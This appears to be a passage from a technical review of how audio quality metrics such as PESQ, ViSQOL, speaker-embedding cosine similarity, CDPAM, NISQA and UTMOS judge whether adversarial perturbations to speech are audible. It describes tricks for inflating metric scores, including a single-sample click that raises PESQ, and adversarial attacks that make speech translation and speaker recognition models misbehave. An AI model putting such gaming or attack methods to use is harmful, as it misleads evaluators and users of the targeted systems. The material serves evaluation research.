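For example, take nine cells of speech and add a perfectly steady noise with a level of 30 dB in each. The levels are in decibels above the bottom of the spectrogram, and each arrow leads from the original to the noisy version:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
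|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 | 40 → 40.4 | 44 → 44.2 | 48 → 48.1 |
| Band 2 | 30 → 33.0 | 34 → 35.5 | 38 → 38.6 |
| Band 3 | 20 → 30.4 | 24 → 31.0 | 28 → 32.1 |

Without noise, NSIM is 1. With noise, the average level rises from 34 to 37.0 dB and the standard deviation falls from 8.79 to 5.87 dB, because the noise fills in the quiet cells. The covariance is 50.2. ViSQOL gives the centre of the window the most weight, but with equal weights and without the tiny constants, the result is

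NSIM = [2 · 34 · 37.0 ÷ (34² + 37.0²)] × [50.2 ÷ (8.79 · 5.87)] ≈ 0.996 × 0.97 ≈ 0.97

The noise is 2 to 10 dB stronger than the speech throughout band 3, so a masking model would probably rate it as audible. NSIM hardly falls because the overall pattern of a strong top band and a weak bottom band is still there. ViSQOL has no masking threshold, so no NSIM value separates audible from inaudible noise.

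If the speech is 20 dB weaker and the noise stays the same, the noise flattens nearly the whole pattern. The first bracket drops to 0.76 and the second to 0.81, which gives an NSIM of 0.61.

### Silence and the final ViSQOL score

NSIM would fall even further in a pause, but ViSQOL's speech mode mostly leaves pauses out. According to the *ViSQOL* documentation, this mode detects speech in the original and compares only the parts that contain it. In the ten-second recording with two seconds of pauses, the hiss would affect the score during the speech and perhaps at the edges of a pause, but not in the middle. If people notice a perturbation mainly between sentences, the score may therefore be too high.

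ViSQOL also has an audio mode, intended mainly for music, which doesn't skip silence. Because NSIM uses decibels, earlier versions of this mode treated the difference between digital silence and an extremely faint background as very large, so a recording could get a very low NSIM even though listeners would hear no change. Chinen and colleagues fixed this by raising very low levels to a minimum before the comparison. Part of that minimum rises with the loudness of the frame, so faint details count for less when the sound is loud.

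ViSQOL's last step converts the NSIM similarity score to a predicted opinion score. The original program used a polynomial curve. In version 3, the audio mode uses a model trained on three sets of listening tests, mostly of compressed music. When recordings were compressed more heavily than any in the training data, an early form of this model sometimes predicted lower quality for higher similarity. The engineers made the model smoother to reduce this problem, although it then fit the listening tests slightly less well.

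ViSQOL's maximum score depends on its settings. In speech mode, two identical recordings score 5.0 by default, or somewhere above 4 if the user turns off the scaling. In audio mode, the maximum is about 4.75. As with PESQ, a score is hard to interpret unless the paper names the mode.

High scores can also mislead. Google's team for Hangouts Meet, a video-calling service, used ViSQOL's audio mode to grade calls under simulated network conditions. Calls averaged 4.21 to 4.28 on near-perfect connections and 3.72 to 3.94 on extremely poor ones, so the damage that the engineers expected people to hear lowered the score by only about half a point. A reader who took 3.9 to mean "good", as on the P.800 scale, would misjudge the calls on extremely poor connections.

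The documentation also warns that single scores "are not very meaningful" and recommends averaging several recordings with the same treatment. Averaging works for a codec, which treats every recording similarly. But if each recording has its own perturbation, the average may hide one that is easy to hear.

### Using these scores for adversarial perturbations

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) used PESQ to measure the "perceptibility" of perturbations added to recordings of 251 speakers. The strongest perturbations cut a speaker-recognition model's accuracy from 94% to 0%. The researchers chose PESQ over listeners, whom they considered potentially more accurate but too slow and expensive.

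When changes were limited to 0.0005 per sample, average PESQ scores were above 4, and one type of perturbation scored about 4.4. These scores are reasonable evidence that the recordings still sounded good, but weaker evidence that people couldn't hear the perturbations. The strongest perturbations had an SNR of around 40 dB. If the speech were played at 78 dBA, noise at that SNR would be at about 38 dBA, which someone in a quiet room could notice during a pause.

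The paper gives the range of PESQ as −0.5 to 4.5, which suggests that its scores are raw narrowband scores. If so, the handset filter removed most of the sound above 3,100 Hz before the comparison. The recordings had frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and about 60% of the energy of white noise in that range lies above 3,100 Hz. A high hiss could have been obvious on headphones but had little effect on the score.

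The perturbations that scored 4.4 on PESQ had an SNR of about 75 dB, so if the speech played at 78 dBA, they would be at roughly 3 dBA. Hardly anyone would hear that, so a PESQ score slightly below the maximum of 4.5 doesn't prove that a perturbation is audible.

The wideband version of PESQ leaves out only frequencies above 7,000 Hz, and ViSQOL's speech mode covers frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Both need recordings with 16,000 samples a second. If a researcher perturbs a podcast with 44,100 samples a second and then converts it to 16,000, the conversion removes everything between 8,000 and 22,050 Hz, including any perturbation there.

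PESQ scales both recordings to a fixed, assumed playback level, so the score stays the same if a listener turns up the volume and uncovers a faint hiss. The compensation in step 5 can also reduce the penalty for changes in how a voice sounds. If a perturbation makes a voice slightly duller throughout, PESQ discounts part of the change, although the speaker's family might notice it.

The metrics can still be useful for the kinds of damage that ordinary audio processing causes. Hines and colleagues found that ViSQOL and POLQA predicted listeners' ratings of internet calls much better than PESQ did, and Torcoli and colleagues found correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 between wideband PESQ and experts' ratings of speech separated from music and effects. But a perturbation computed to change a neural network's output may not sound like any of these kinds of damage. According to ViSQOL's documentation,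 the program works reasonably well for some uses outside codecs and communication networks and poorly for others.

### When someone optimises the score

A metric becomes much less reliable if someone adjusts a recording to improve its score. Research on speech enhancement, in which a neural network removes noise from speech, provides the clearest evidence. de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained one network only to maximise PESQ and another to match the clean recording sample by sample. They then compared the results on the same test recordings:

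| Recording | PESQ | POLQA |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 |
| Output of the sample-matching network | 2.78 | 3.87 |
| Output of the PESQ-maximising network | 3.82 | 1.46 |

The network, named the PESQetarian, had a PESQ score of 3.82, which would have put it among the best in the field. But ten audio experts rated its output the worst of all the versions, below even the untreated noisy speech, because the network had added high-pitched sounds that PESQ barely penalised. POLQA detected the problem, but it could score only a little over half of the recordings because many were too short.

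The researchers trained a third network to get a high PESQ score while distorting the speech. It learned to put a huge click at the start of the recording. When they tried the click alone, replacing only the first sample of each noisy recording with a very large number, the average PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, even though the noise was still there.

The trick works because the click contains so much energy that PESQ miscalculates the recording's level during the adjustment in step 1, and then badly underestimates the disturbance. PESQ doesn't count the click itself, because the click is on the first sample and each frame fades in from zero. The ITU recommends at least half a second of silence at the start and end of a recording, but the programs don't enforce this.

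A further experiment is closer to how people compute adversarial perturbations. The researchers adjusted individual samples in six noisy recordings to raise PESQ, leaving the first and last few hundred samples alone to rule out the click. The average PESQ score rose from 1.91 to 3.76, but POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and the ratio of speech to distortion fell from 8.5 to 0.5 dB. In informal listening, the researchers heard distortion and strong noise, some of it louder than before.

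Little or nothing in these networks' training besides PESQ favored natural-sounding speech. Researchers usually make PESQ only one of several training goals, which might prevent such extreme results. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) tested this milder use by comparing three versions of one enhancement network, each trained with a different weight on PESQ. Twelve audio experts listened to pairs of recordings on headphones in a soundproof booth and chose the one that sounded better.

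| Weight of PESQ in training | PESQ on familiar kinds of noise | PESQ on unfamiliar recordings | Listeners' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.85 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 2.26 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 2.32 | 0.095 |

The last column comes from a statistical model that gives each version a strength based on all the pairs. The chance that listeners prefer one version to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Listeners would prefer the version trained without PESQ to the high-PESQ version about 85% of the time, and to the medium version about 59% of the time. PESQ ranked the three versions in the opposite order.

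On familiar kinds of noise, listeners liked the medium version about as much as the one without PESQ, so optimising a little for PESQ doesn't always do noticeable harm. In a second type of network, adding a PESQ goal hardly changed the computed scores on familiar noise and slightly lowered PESQ on unfamiliar recordings. Listeners still preferred the version without it, by a margin that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03).

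Torcoli and colleagues saw a similar failure in an earlier listening test of several enhancement methods, one of them trained to raise PESQ. Wideband PESQ had a correlation of only 0.28 with the listeners' ratings.

All this evidence comes from removing noise, but the reason for the failure also applies to adding it, as an adversarial perturbation does. A search for high PESQ scores will favour any change that PESQ doesn't penalise, whether or not people can hear it. Someone who tunes a perturbation to keep PESQ high might end up with sound outside the metric's frequency range, or with noise that stays just inside the dead zone. The final score would then show that the tuning had worked, but would be poor evidence of how the recording sounds. Trying 50 perturbations and keeping the one with the best PESQ score creates a weaker form of the same bias.

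A second metric is a useful check only if it differs enough from the first. Researchers often report PESQ alongside three "composite" scores, for the speech signal, the background noise and overall quality, but the formulas for these scores include PESQ. In the 2026 study, PESQ accounted for 59% of the variation in the signal score, 69% in the background score and 91% in the overall score, so an inflated PESQ would inflate them too. POLQA revealed that the PESQetarian's PESQ score was inflated, but on the familiar noise it rated the medium-PESQ version slightly above the one without PESQ (4.40 against 4.32), while listeners rated the two about equally. If someone has tuned a perturbation against a metric, a listening test is therefore much stronger evidence than another computed score.

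## What do embedding similarity and learned quality predictors measure?

Engineers wrote most of the rules in PESQ and ViSQOL by hand. Researchers who study adversarial perturbations also use neural networks trained on examples to compare or grade recordings. The meaning of a network's scores depends on the examples it was trained on.

| Measure | Needs the original? | What the network learned from | What a good score suggests |
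|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | Yes | Recordings labelled by speaker | The voice still matches |
| DPAM | Yes | Whether listeners called two recordings identical | Listeners would hear little or no difference |
| CDPAM | Yes | The same answers, plus which of two versions sounded closer to the original | The recording sounds close to the original |
| DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS | No | Listeners' quality ratings | Listeners would rate the recording highly |

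### From a recording to a vector

A speaker encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into a fixed-length list of values describing the voice, called a vector or an embedding. Resemblyzer, a free speaker encoder, summarises a voice in 256 values, according to its documentation, *Analyze and compare voices with deep learning*. Nobody decides in advance what each value stands for.

Resemblyzer's network comes from *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (2017). During training, the network converts several recordings from each of many speakers into vectors, and the average of a speaker's vectors serves as that speaker's centre. Training adjusts the network to move each vector closer to its own speaker's centre and further from the other speakers' centres. As a result, two recordings of the same person usually produce similar vectors, even if the words differ.

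The usual measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

For example, suppose an encoder represents each recording with only three values, giving the original the vector (2, 1, 2) and the perturbed one (2, 2, 1).

1. Multiply the matching values and add the results: 2·2 + 1·2 + 2·1 = 8.
2. Find the length of each vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values: √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 for both.
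3. Divide the first result by the product of the lengths: 8 ÷ (3 · 3) ≈ 0.89.

If another speaker's vector is (2, −2, 1), its cosine with the original is only 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Doubling every value in a vector doesn't change the cosine.

The verification system in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018) averages the vectors of several recordings known to come from the speaker, then calculates the cosine between this average and the new recording's vector. It estimates the probability that the speaker is the same by multiplying the cosine by one number and adding another, so a cosine of 0.89 doesn't mean there is an 89% chance that it is.

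### VSIM and VSIM-E

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two speaker encoders to measure how much its perturbations change a voice. VSIM is the cosine similarity between Resemblyzer's vectors for the original and perturbed recordings. VSIM-E is the same calculation with a speaker encoder from *Seamless* (2023), whose speech translation models were the main target of the attacks. Those models are designed to keep the speaker's tone, emotion and vocal style.

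VSIM measures speaker similarity, unlike the similarly named ViSQOL, which measures sound quality. Other papers use almost the same abbreviation with a different encoder. In *SeamlessExpressiveLM* (2024), for example, "VSim" means vocal style similarity and is computed with WavLM. A score of 0.8 in one paper may therefore mean something different from 0.8 in another.

VSIM and VSIM-E can't be compared directly either. In the translation study, recordings with strong random noise averaged about 0.49 on VSIM and −0.09 on VSIM-E. VSIM can't fall below 0 because Resemblyzer's network never outputs negative values.

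A cosine similarity is hard to interpret without reference values from clean speech. Suppose a perturbed recording has a VSIM of 0.8. If two clean recordings of the same person usually score 0.9 and recordings of different people score 0.75, the perturbation has changed the voice a lot, as measured by the encoder. If different people usually score 0.5 instead, the same 0.8 suggests that the voice is much better preserved.

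Resemblyzer's documentation says that it works best on English, but Liu and colleagues used two speakers in each of six languages, so only two of the 12 original recordings were in English. This matters less when comparing two kinds of noise on the same recordings than when judging whether a particular VSIM is high.

### Why speaker similarity is a poor test of audibility

A speaker encoder's embedding may change very little when a recording gains a hiss that people hear easily. Training moves embeddings of the same person's voice closer together, even if one recording was made next to a humming fridge and another in a quiet bedroom, so the network becomes insensitive to the hum. Resemblyzer's documentation describes the program as "robust to noise", which is useful for recognising people but not for measuring noise.

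Resemblyzer also shortens long silences, where a steady hiss is easiest to hear, before it calculates the vector. A message with an obvious hiss between sentences could therefore have a VSIM close to 1.

Speaker encoders can also react strongly to changes that people barely hear. The strongest perturbations Jati and colleagues tested defeated a speaker-recognition model at an SNR of around 40 dB. *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* is an early demonstration of attacks on such networks.

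Some tools that protect against voice cloning exploit this weakness by changing the recording so that an encoder extracts the wrong voice but people still hear the right one. A low cosine similarity from the targeted encoder shows that the protection works, but it doesn't show that people who know the speaker would notice a different voice.

VSIM-E could also be too low or too high because its encoder comes from the same family as the attacked model. Liu and colleagues used a Seamless model's responses to compute most of their perturbations. An encoder from that family may share training data or parts with the model, so it might respond to the perturbations more or less than an unrelated encoder would.

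It is hard to tell how serious this is because Liu and colleagues don't specify which Seamless encoder they used. *SeamlessExpressiveLM* follows the Seamless paper in measuring vocal style with WavLM, which would be more independent than a component of the translation model. Either way, VSIM-E results should be checked with an encoder from outside the Seamless family. Playing both recordings to listeners and asking whether the same person is speaking would give the most direct evidence.

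### Distances learned from listeners

Researchers can also train a network directly on listeners' judgments. Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) trained DPAM, a full-reference metric, this way in *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*. They played online workers pairs of recordings about 2.5 seconds long and asked whether the two were exactly the same or different.

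Most answers would have been useless for training if the differences had been very large or very small. The researchers therefore searched for each listener's just-noticeable difference, the strength at which the listener is equally likely to answer "same" or "different". After each answer, a program updated its estimate of this point and used it to choose the strength of the next change. The listeners gave 25,782 "same" answers and 26,130 "different" ones, which suggests the search worked well.

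Each listener judged 30 pairs, including six with obvious differences. If a listener missed any of those six, the researchers discarded all of that listener's answers. They kept 1,812 of 2,000 sets, with about 55,000 judgements in total.

A neural network processes sound in layers, and each layer produces its own set of values, called activations. DPAM compares the activations for the two recordings:

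D(x, x') = Σ (1 ÷ (T · C)) · ‖w ⊙ (F(x) − F(x'))‖₁

F(x) and F(x') are the activations in one layer, with T time steps and C channels, each of which responds to a different feature of the sound. The weights w make some channels count more than others. The formula averages the weighted absolute differences within each layer, then adds the layer averages together. A small second network uses the distance D to predict whether a listener would answer "same" or "different". Training adjusts the weights and the main network until the predictions fit the listeners' answers.

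DPAM is much closer than PESQ to a test of detectability, because the listeners whose judgments trained it compared two recordings directly. But it can be unreliable when differences are large, since nearly all of its training examples were close to the just-noticeable difference.

Manocha, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *CDPAM*, tried to fix this in three stages. They first trained a network on roughly 100,000 artificial examples, without listener judgements, and it learned to describe acoustic conditions such as noise and echo separately from the content of the recording. They then trained the metric on the same listener answers used to train DPAM. Finally, they added about 30,000 judgements in which people heard a reference and two altered versions and chose the closer one.

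They compared the metrics with listeners' ratings from several earlier studies. These are four of the eight sets of rank correlations, with 1 for perfect agreement:

| Type of speech | PESQ | ViSQOL | DPAM | CDPAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High frequencies filled in by software | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Generated by neural networks | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Echo removed | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
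| Background noise removed | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The first row contains very subtle differences. When listeners chose which of two versions in that set was closer to the reference, DPAM matched their choice 88% of the time and CDPAM 76%. PESQ matched it 38% of the time and ViSQOL 44%, both below chance. This is a good reason not to rely on PESQ or ViSQOL for changes near the limit of hearing.

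But DPAM isn't better for every kind of change. On a set of artificial changes like those used in its training, including noise, echo and compression, it matched listeners' choices 72% of the time, compared with 86% for PESQ and 88% for CDPAM.

Neither metric was trained on adversarial perturbations. The training data used white noise, pink noise (which is stronger at low frequencies), applause, dripping water and room noise. A perturbation that sounds like white noise may be similar enough to these for the metrics to work, but we have little reason to trust either one on a perturbation that sounds like faint speech or chirping. Training also made CDPAM insensitive to volume changes of up to 20 dB, so, like PESQ, it can't account for the listener's playback volume.

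Embeddings not trained on listeners' judgments are even less predictable. Manocha and colleagues tested VGGish, a general sound-recognition network, while developing DPAM. Its rank correlation with listeners' judgments was 0.51 on speech with filled-in high frequencies but −0.41 on speech generated by neural networks. On the generated speech, it tended to rank the worse recordings as closer to the originals.

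### Predicting quality from one recording

A no-reference predictor learns from recordings that people have already rated. It then estimates how listeners would rate a new recording without comparing it with anything. Three of these predictors are common in speech research:

- **DNSMOS P.835** is for noisy speech and software that removes noise. It predicts separate scores for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality.
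- **NISQA** predicts overall quality and four further scores, for noisiness, changes in tone colour, interruptions and loudness.
- **UTMOS** learned from synthetic speech made by 187 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems.

*Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) reports that, in UTMOS's original task, its average scores for different systems had a rank correlation above 0.9 with listeners' ratings. The paper also cites evidence that such predictors can do poorly on noisy speech, singing, unfamiliar languages and newer speech generators. UTMOS learned mostly about the flaws of synthetic voices, and these may not sound much like a perturbation added to real speech.

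Even an accurate no-reference predictor can't show whether a perturbation is detectable. If a tool replaced the speaker's voice with someone else's, the result could still sound excellent and get a top score. An unaltered recording could get a low score because it was noisy. Researchers should therefore at least report the scores of the originals.

Jin and colleagues used NISQA to evaluate AudioShield, their tool for protecting calls from automatic transcription. AudioShield changes a compressed representation of the speech and rebuilds the audio from it. The researchers considered SNR unsuitable because this process doesn't add noise to the original audio. AudioShield averaged 2.28 out of 5 on NISQA across ten versions of the perturbation, compared with 1.48 for AdvDDoS and 1.14 for a method by Zong and colleagues. Unaltered speech scored 3.99.

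They also recruited 53 people online to rate 25 clips and kept 49 sets of answers after removing people who gave every clip the same score. The table compares their ratings with NISQA. It also includes the method of Neekhara and colleagues, and a separate test on longer recordings:

| Method | Listeners' ratings | NISQA, clips of 1 to 5 seconds | NISQA, clips of 8 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
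| AudioShield | 2.91 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Neekhara and colleagues | 1.56 | 1.71 | 2.28 |
| AdvDDoS | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Zong and colleagues | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.25 |

NISQA ranked the four methods in the same order as the listeners. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a random order of four methods would match about one time in 24. AudioShield led the next best method by 1.35 points in the listeners' ratings but by only 0.74 in NISQA's.

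On the longer clips, that advantage in NISQA score fell to 0.15, mainly because the method of Neekhara and colleagues scored much higher. It isn't clear whether people would also have found the noise less annoying in longer recordings.

These results are good evidence that AudioShield sounds better than the other three methods on short clips, but not that its changes are inaudible. AudioShield's NISQA score was about 1.7 points below that of unaltered speech, and listeners rated it near the middle of the scale.

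### Why correlations range from 0.22 to 0.96

Two studies of altered audio give very different impressions of how well computed scores agree with listeners' judgments. The first, by Liu and colleagues (not the group that attacked Seamless), is the music study in which SNR was a poor guide to perceived similarity.

One study compared ten metrics with listeners' forced-choice judgements of which version was closer to the original. The best metric had a rank correlation of only 0.44 with those judgements, and 0.35 with listeners' ratings of the clips. It was Fréchet audio distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of embeddings, computed on embeddings from MERT, a network trained on music. CDPAM's correlation with the forced-choice judgements was 0.22, lower than the 0.26 for SNR, although CDPAM had reached between 0.61 and 0.93 on speech.

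Liu and colleagues then built a perceptual model, PAMT, on top of MERT. They left MERT unchanged and trained a smaller network to convert its embeddings into new ones. Training moved the new embeddings of an original clip and its altered version closer together, and moved those of unrelated clips apart. The smaller network also received a description of the alteration, such as its type and strength, so that it could adjust for each one.

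On the fifth of the data held out for testing, PAMT's correlation with the forced-choice judgements was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a simpler network on top of MERT. Training on altered clips therefore helped, but the test clips had the same six types of alteration as the training clips, so PAMT might do worse on perturbations computed to fool a model.

Training could also teach the network to ignore audible differences. Liu and colleagues describe the alterations used in training as imperceptible, but the ranges they list include pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%. Almost anyone would hear the largest of these, yet the training moves the embeddings of the original and altered speech closer together.

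In the second study, Huang and Toda found that PESQ agreed very well with listeners. They took recordings of read English and tried to lower the UTMOS score while keeping the perceived quality high. They changed either the samples directly, a spectrogram that a neural network then converted back into sound, or the internal code of EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio.

Fourteen people each rated 80 samples from 1 to 5. There were ten from each of these versions:

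| Version | Listeners' ratings | PESQ | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.46 | 4.50 | 4.30 |
| Random noise | 2.01 | 1.32 | 2.51 |
| Samples changed, milder | 3.61 | 3.58 | 3.12 |
| Samples changed, stronger | 2.69 | 2.35 | 1.50 |
| Spectrogram changed, milder | 2.24 | 2.34 | 2.16 |
| Spectrogram changed, stronger | 1.96 | 2.19 | 1.35 |
| EnCodec changed, milder | 3.50 | 3.41 | 2.01 |
| EnCodec changed, stronger | 3.11 | 3.21 | 1.36 |

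PESQ's linear correlation with the ratings was 0.90 for individual samples and 0.96 for the averages of the eight versions. UTMOS's correlation for the same averages was 0.68. When the originals were left out, it fell to 0.30, while PESQ's was still 0.92.

The two studies' results don't conflict, because they tested metrics on different tasks. Liu and colleagues, who didn't test PESQ, had listeners make comparisons such as whether a faster piece of music was closer to the original than a noisy one. Huang and Toda's listeners only had to rate how good a speech recording sounded, and some recordings were much worse than others.

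A wide range of quality can greatly increase a correlation. Suppose a metric equals the listeners' rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of e. If the ratings have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is

r = s ÷ √(s² + e²)

With an error of 0.5 and ratings that vary by 1 point, the correlation is 0.89. If all the recordings sound similar and the ratings vary by only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the metric is just as accurate. This may partly explain why PESQ does so poorly on subtle differences. The low correlations in music, where some changes were drastic, probably have more to do with comparing such different kinds of change than with a narrow range of ratings.

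The human scores also differ in reliability. Each sample in the UTMOS study had 14 ratings, and averaging them removed much of the disagreement between listeners. The music study had 45,000 forced-choice trials for 45,000 pairs of altered clips, so only one person judged each pair, and even a perfect metric couldn't predict every choice. Averaging ten samples per version helps explain why PESQ's correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.96.

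The UTMOS study is the more relevant of the two for checking a perturbation in speech. It supports using PESQ to tell good recordings from bad ones if nobody has tuned the perturbation to improve PESQ. It doesn't show that PESQ can detect the faintest audible change, because every altered version sounded clearly worse than the original.

### Fooling the predictors

Adversarial perturbations can mislead quality predictors as well as speech recognisers. In the table, UTMOS scored random noise higher (2.51) than the stronger EnCodec version (1.36), but listeners much preferred the EnCodec version.

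Huang and Toda found it easier to fool UTMOS in the opposite direction, making a recording sound bad while keeping its score high. When they changed the samples directly, the first adjustment added strong white noise, and the UTMOS and PESQ scores both fell sharply. Further small adjustments brought the UTMOS score back up, but PESQ stayed low. Huang and Toda didn't run a listening test on these recordings because they considered the damage too severe to need one, so the evidence that the recordings sounded bad comes from PESQ and their own listening.

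As with PESQ, this failure matters most when someone uses the score to tune a perturbation. When Huang and Toda added ordinary random noise instead, UTMOS correctly fell as the noise got stronger. They conclude that people can still use UTMOS to evaluate recordings, but should be cautious if the recordings were optimised for it, even indirectly.

An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples* (Lin, Tseng and Tsao, 2022), attacked DNSMOS P.835 with perturbations whose peaks were at least 30 dB below the peak of the recording. In one example, a perturbation with a peak 36 dB below that of the speech lowered the scores for speech, background and overall quality from 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to about 1 each.

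To check whether people heard such changes, the researchers asked 35 participants to judge whether the recordings in each of 30 pairs were identical or different. In 21 pairs, one recording was perturbed, and in the other nine the two were identical. Participants could replay the recordings as often as they liked. Each participant got between 8 and 17 answers right, and the researchers compared these scores with the 15 expected from guessing.

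That comparison can't show whether anyone heard the perturbations. A person who heard nothing and answered "identical" every time would get only 9 right. Someone who heard the perturbation in eight pairs and answered "identical" for the rest would get 17. Scores therefore depend partly on response bias, so separate hit and false-alarm rates would have been more informative.

The answers for individual pairs are more convincing evidence that most people found the perturbations hard to hear, even with the original available. No pair received more than ten "different" answers from the 35 participants, and one of the two pairs that received ten consisted of identical recordings. A large fall in a DNSMOS score therefore does not prove that a recording sounds worse.

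Lin and colleagues also retrained DNSMOS to give perturbed recordings the same scores as the originals. On new recordings, this cut the average error caused by the perturbations by more than half. However, they had computed those perturbations against the original network, so an attacker who computed new ones against the retrained network might still fool it.

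## Does adversarial noise sound better than random noise of equal energy?

Every sample of adversarial noise is computed to mislead a model, so the noise isn't random. Most of its energy may lie at certain frequencies, and it may rise and fall with the speech or contain chirps that resemble a voice. Any of these features could make it easier or harder to hear than random noise of equal energy.

To find out, researchers make a second version of the recording with random noise of the same total energy in place of the perturbation. Both versions then have the same SNR, so if listeners prefer one, energy can't be the reason. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of a quality score is due to the perturbation's energy and how much to its structure. For example, the recordings in *TransferBreaker* scored 3.0 on PESQ at an SNR of 27 dB, but white noise at 27 dB might have scored higher, lower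 or the same.

The comparison also matters for studies that substitute random noise for adversarial perturbations. In the music study with 200 volunteers, Liu and colleagues imitated attacks partly with Gaussian noise (whose samples follow a bell curve), uniform noise, and noise confined to one critical band. If adversarial perturbations sound different from random noise of the same energy, the volunteers' judgements may not apply to real attacks.

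### What "the same strength" means

Researchers often describe the strength of a perturbation by ε, the largest change they allow to any sample. But two noises can obey the same limit and have different energies. If every sample is either +ε or −ε, the energy per sample is ε². If the samples are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the energy per sample is the average of u² over that range:

(1 ÷ 2ε) · ∫ u² du = ε² ÷ 3, with the integral running from −ε to ε

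The ±ε noise therefore has three times the energy of the uniform noise, a gap of 10 · log₁₀(3) ≈ 4.8 dB. Other kinds of noise that a researcher might describe as having "strength ε" differ even more:

| Noise | Energy per sample | Level relative to ±ε noise | Does it stay within ε? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample is +ε or −ε | ε² | 0 dB | Yes |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | ε²/3 | −4.8 dB | Yes |
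| Gaussian, standard deviation ε | ε² | 0 dB | No, about a third of samples exceed it |
| Gaussian, standard deviation ε/3 | ε²/9 | −9.5 dB | Almost always |
| Random ±ε noise, then filtered to 1,000–4,000 Hz | 3ε²/8 | −4.3 dB | Not necessarily |

The last row assumes 16,000 samples a second, so the filter keeps three-eighths of the original frequency range.

Some methods push nearly every sample of a perturbation to the limit, ε, while others leave most samples well inside it. Jati and colleagues found that different methods produced different SNRs and PESQ scores at the same ε. Uniform noise drawn from between −ε and ε is 4.8 dB quieter than a perturbation whose samples are all −ε or ε, so it could easily sound better for that reason alone.

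The solution is to measure the finished perturbation δ and scale the random noise u to match:

n = u · √(Σ δ² ÷ Σ u²)

The researcher has to match the energy of the two noises after any filtering, because a filter changes the energy. Huang and Toda used random noise as a baseline for their attacks on UTMOS, but they added it at several amplitudes to see how the scores changed, not to test which noise sounds better at equal energy.

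### A comparison on speech translation

The speech translation study by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the music researchers) directly compares adversarial and random noise. For each of 12 recordings, they computed perturbations meant to make a Seamless model produce one of five insulting sentences instead of the correct translation, giving 60 cases per setting. They filtered the perturbations to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz and tried limits of ε = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. They also varied how many output languages they used to compute the perturbation, from English alone to English, Mandarin, German and French.

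These are large perturbations. If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.1, uniform noise with ε = 0.01 has an SNR of about 25 dB. With ε = 0.1 the SNR is about 5 dB, and with ε = 0.5 it is −9 dB, so the noise has about eight times the power of the speech. The study's perturbations may have had somewhat different SNRs, depending on how close their samples were to ±ε.

Each cell in the table gives the average score for the adversarial perturbation, then for random noise. VSIM and VSIM-E both measure speaker similarity, and VSIM-E uses an encoder from Seamless. Higher is better in every column.

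| ε | Languages | PESQ | VSIM | VSIM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.14 / 1.07 | 0.466 / 0.489 | 0.26 / −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.07 / 1.01 | 0.476 / 0.488 | 0.25 / −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.23 / 1.04 | 0.471 / 0.483 | 0.24 / −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.12 / 1.02 | 0.472 / 0.477 | 0.24 / −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.41 / 1.45 | 0.615 / 0.591 | 0.42 / 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.41 / 1.41 | 0.600 / 0.575 | 0.40 / 0.13 |
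| 0.1 | 3 | 1.39 / 1.37 | 0.592 / 0.558 | 0.39 / 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.38 / 1.36 | 0.588 / 0.559 | 0.39 / 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.37 / 2.66 | 0.835 / 0.837 | 0.67 / 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.33 / 2.63 | 0.829 / 0.831 | 0.67 / 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 2.31 / 2.61 | 0.822 / 0.826 | 0.66 / 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 2.30 / 2.61 | 0.823 / 0.826 | 0.66 / 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their adversarial perturbations harm the speech less than equally strong random noise, particularly on VSIM-E. The table supports this for VSIM-E, where the adversarial version scores better in all 12 rows, but on PESQ and VSIM together it scores better in only 11 of 24 comparisons.

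At ε = 0.5, the adversarial version has the higher PESQ score, but every score is between 1.0 and 1.25. On any version of PESQ, scores this low predict that listeners would rate both recordings as bad. At ε = 0.1, the two score nearly the same. At ε = 0.01, random noise scores about 0.3 points higher in every row. This setting is the most relevant to audibility because it is the only one of the three where the speech isn't badly degraded.

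Neither type of noise consistently scores better on VSIM. Random noise is slightly ahead at ε = 0.5, adversarial noise is ahead at 0.1, and the two differ by at most 0.004 at 0.01.

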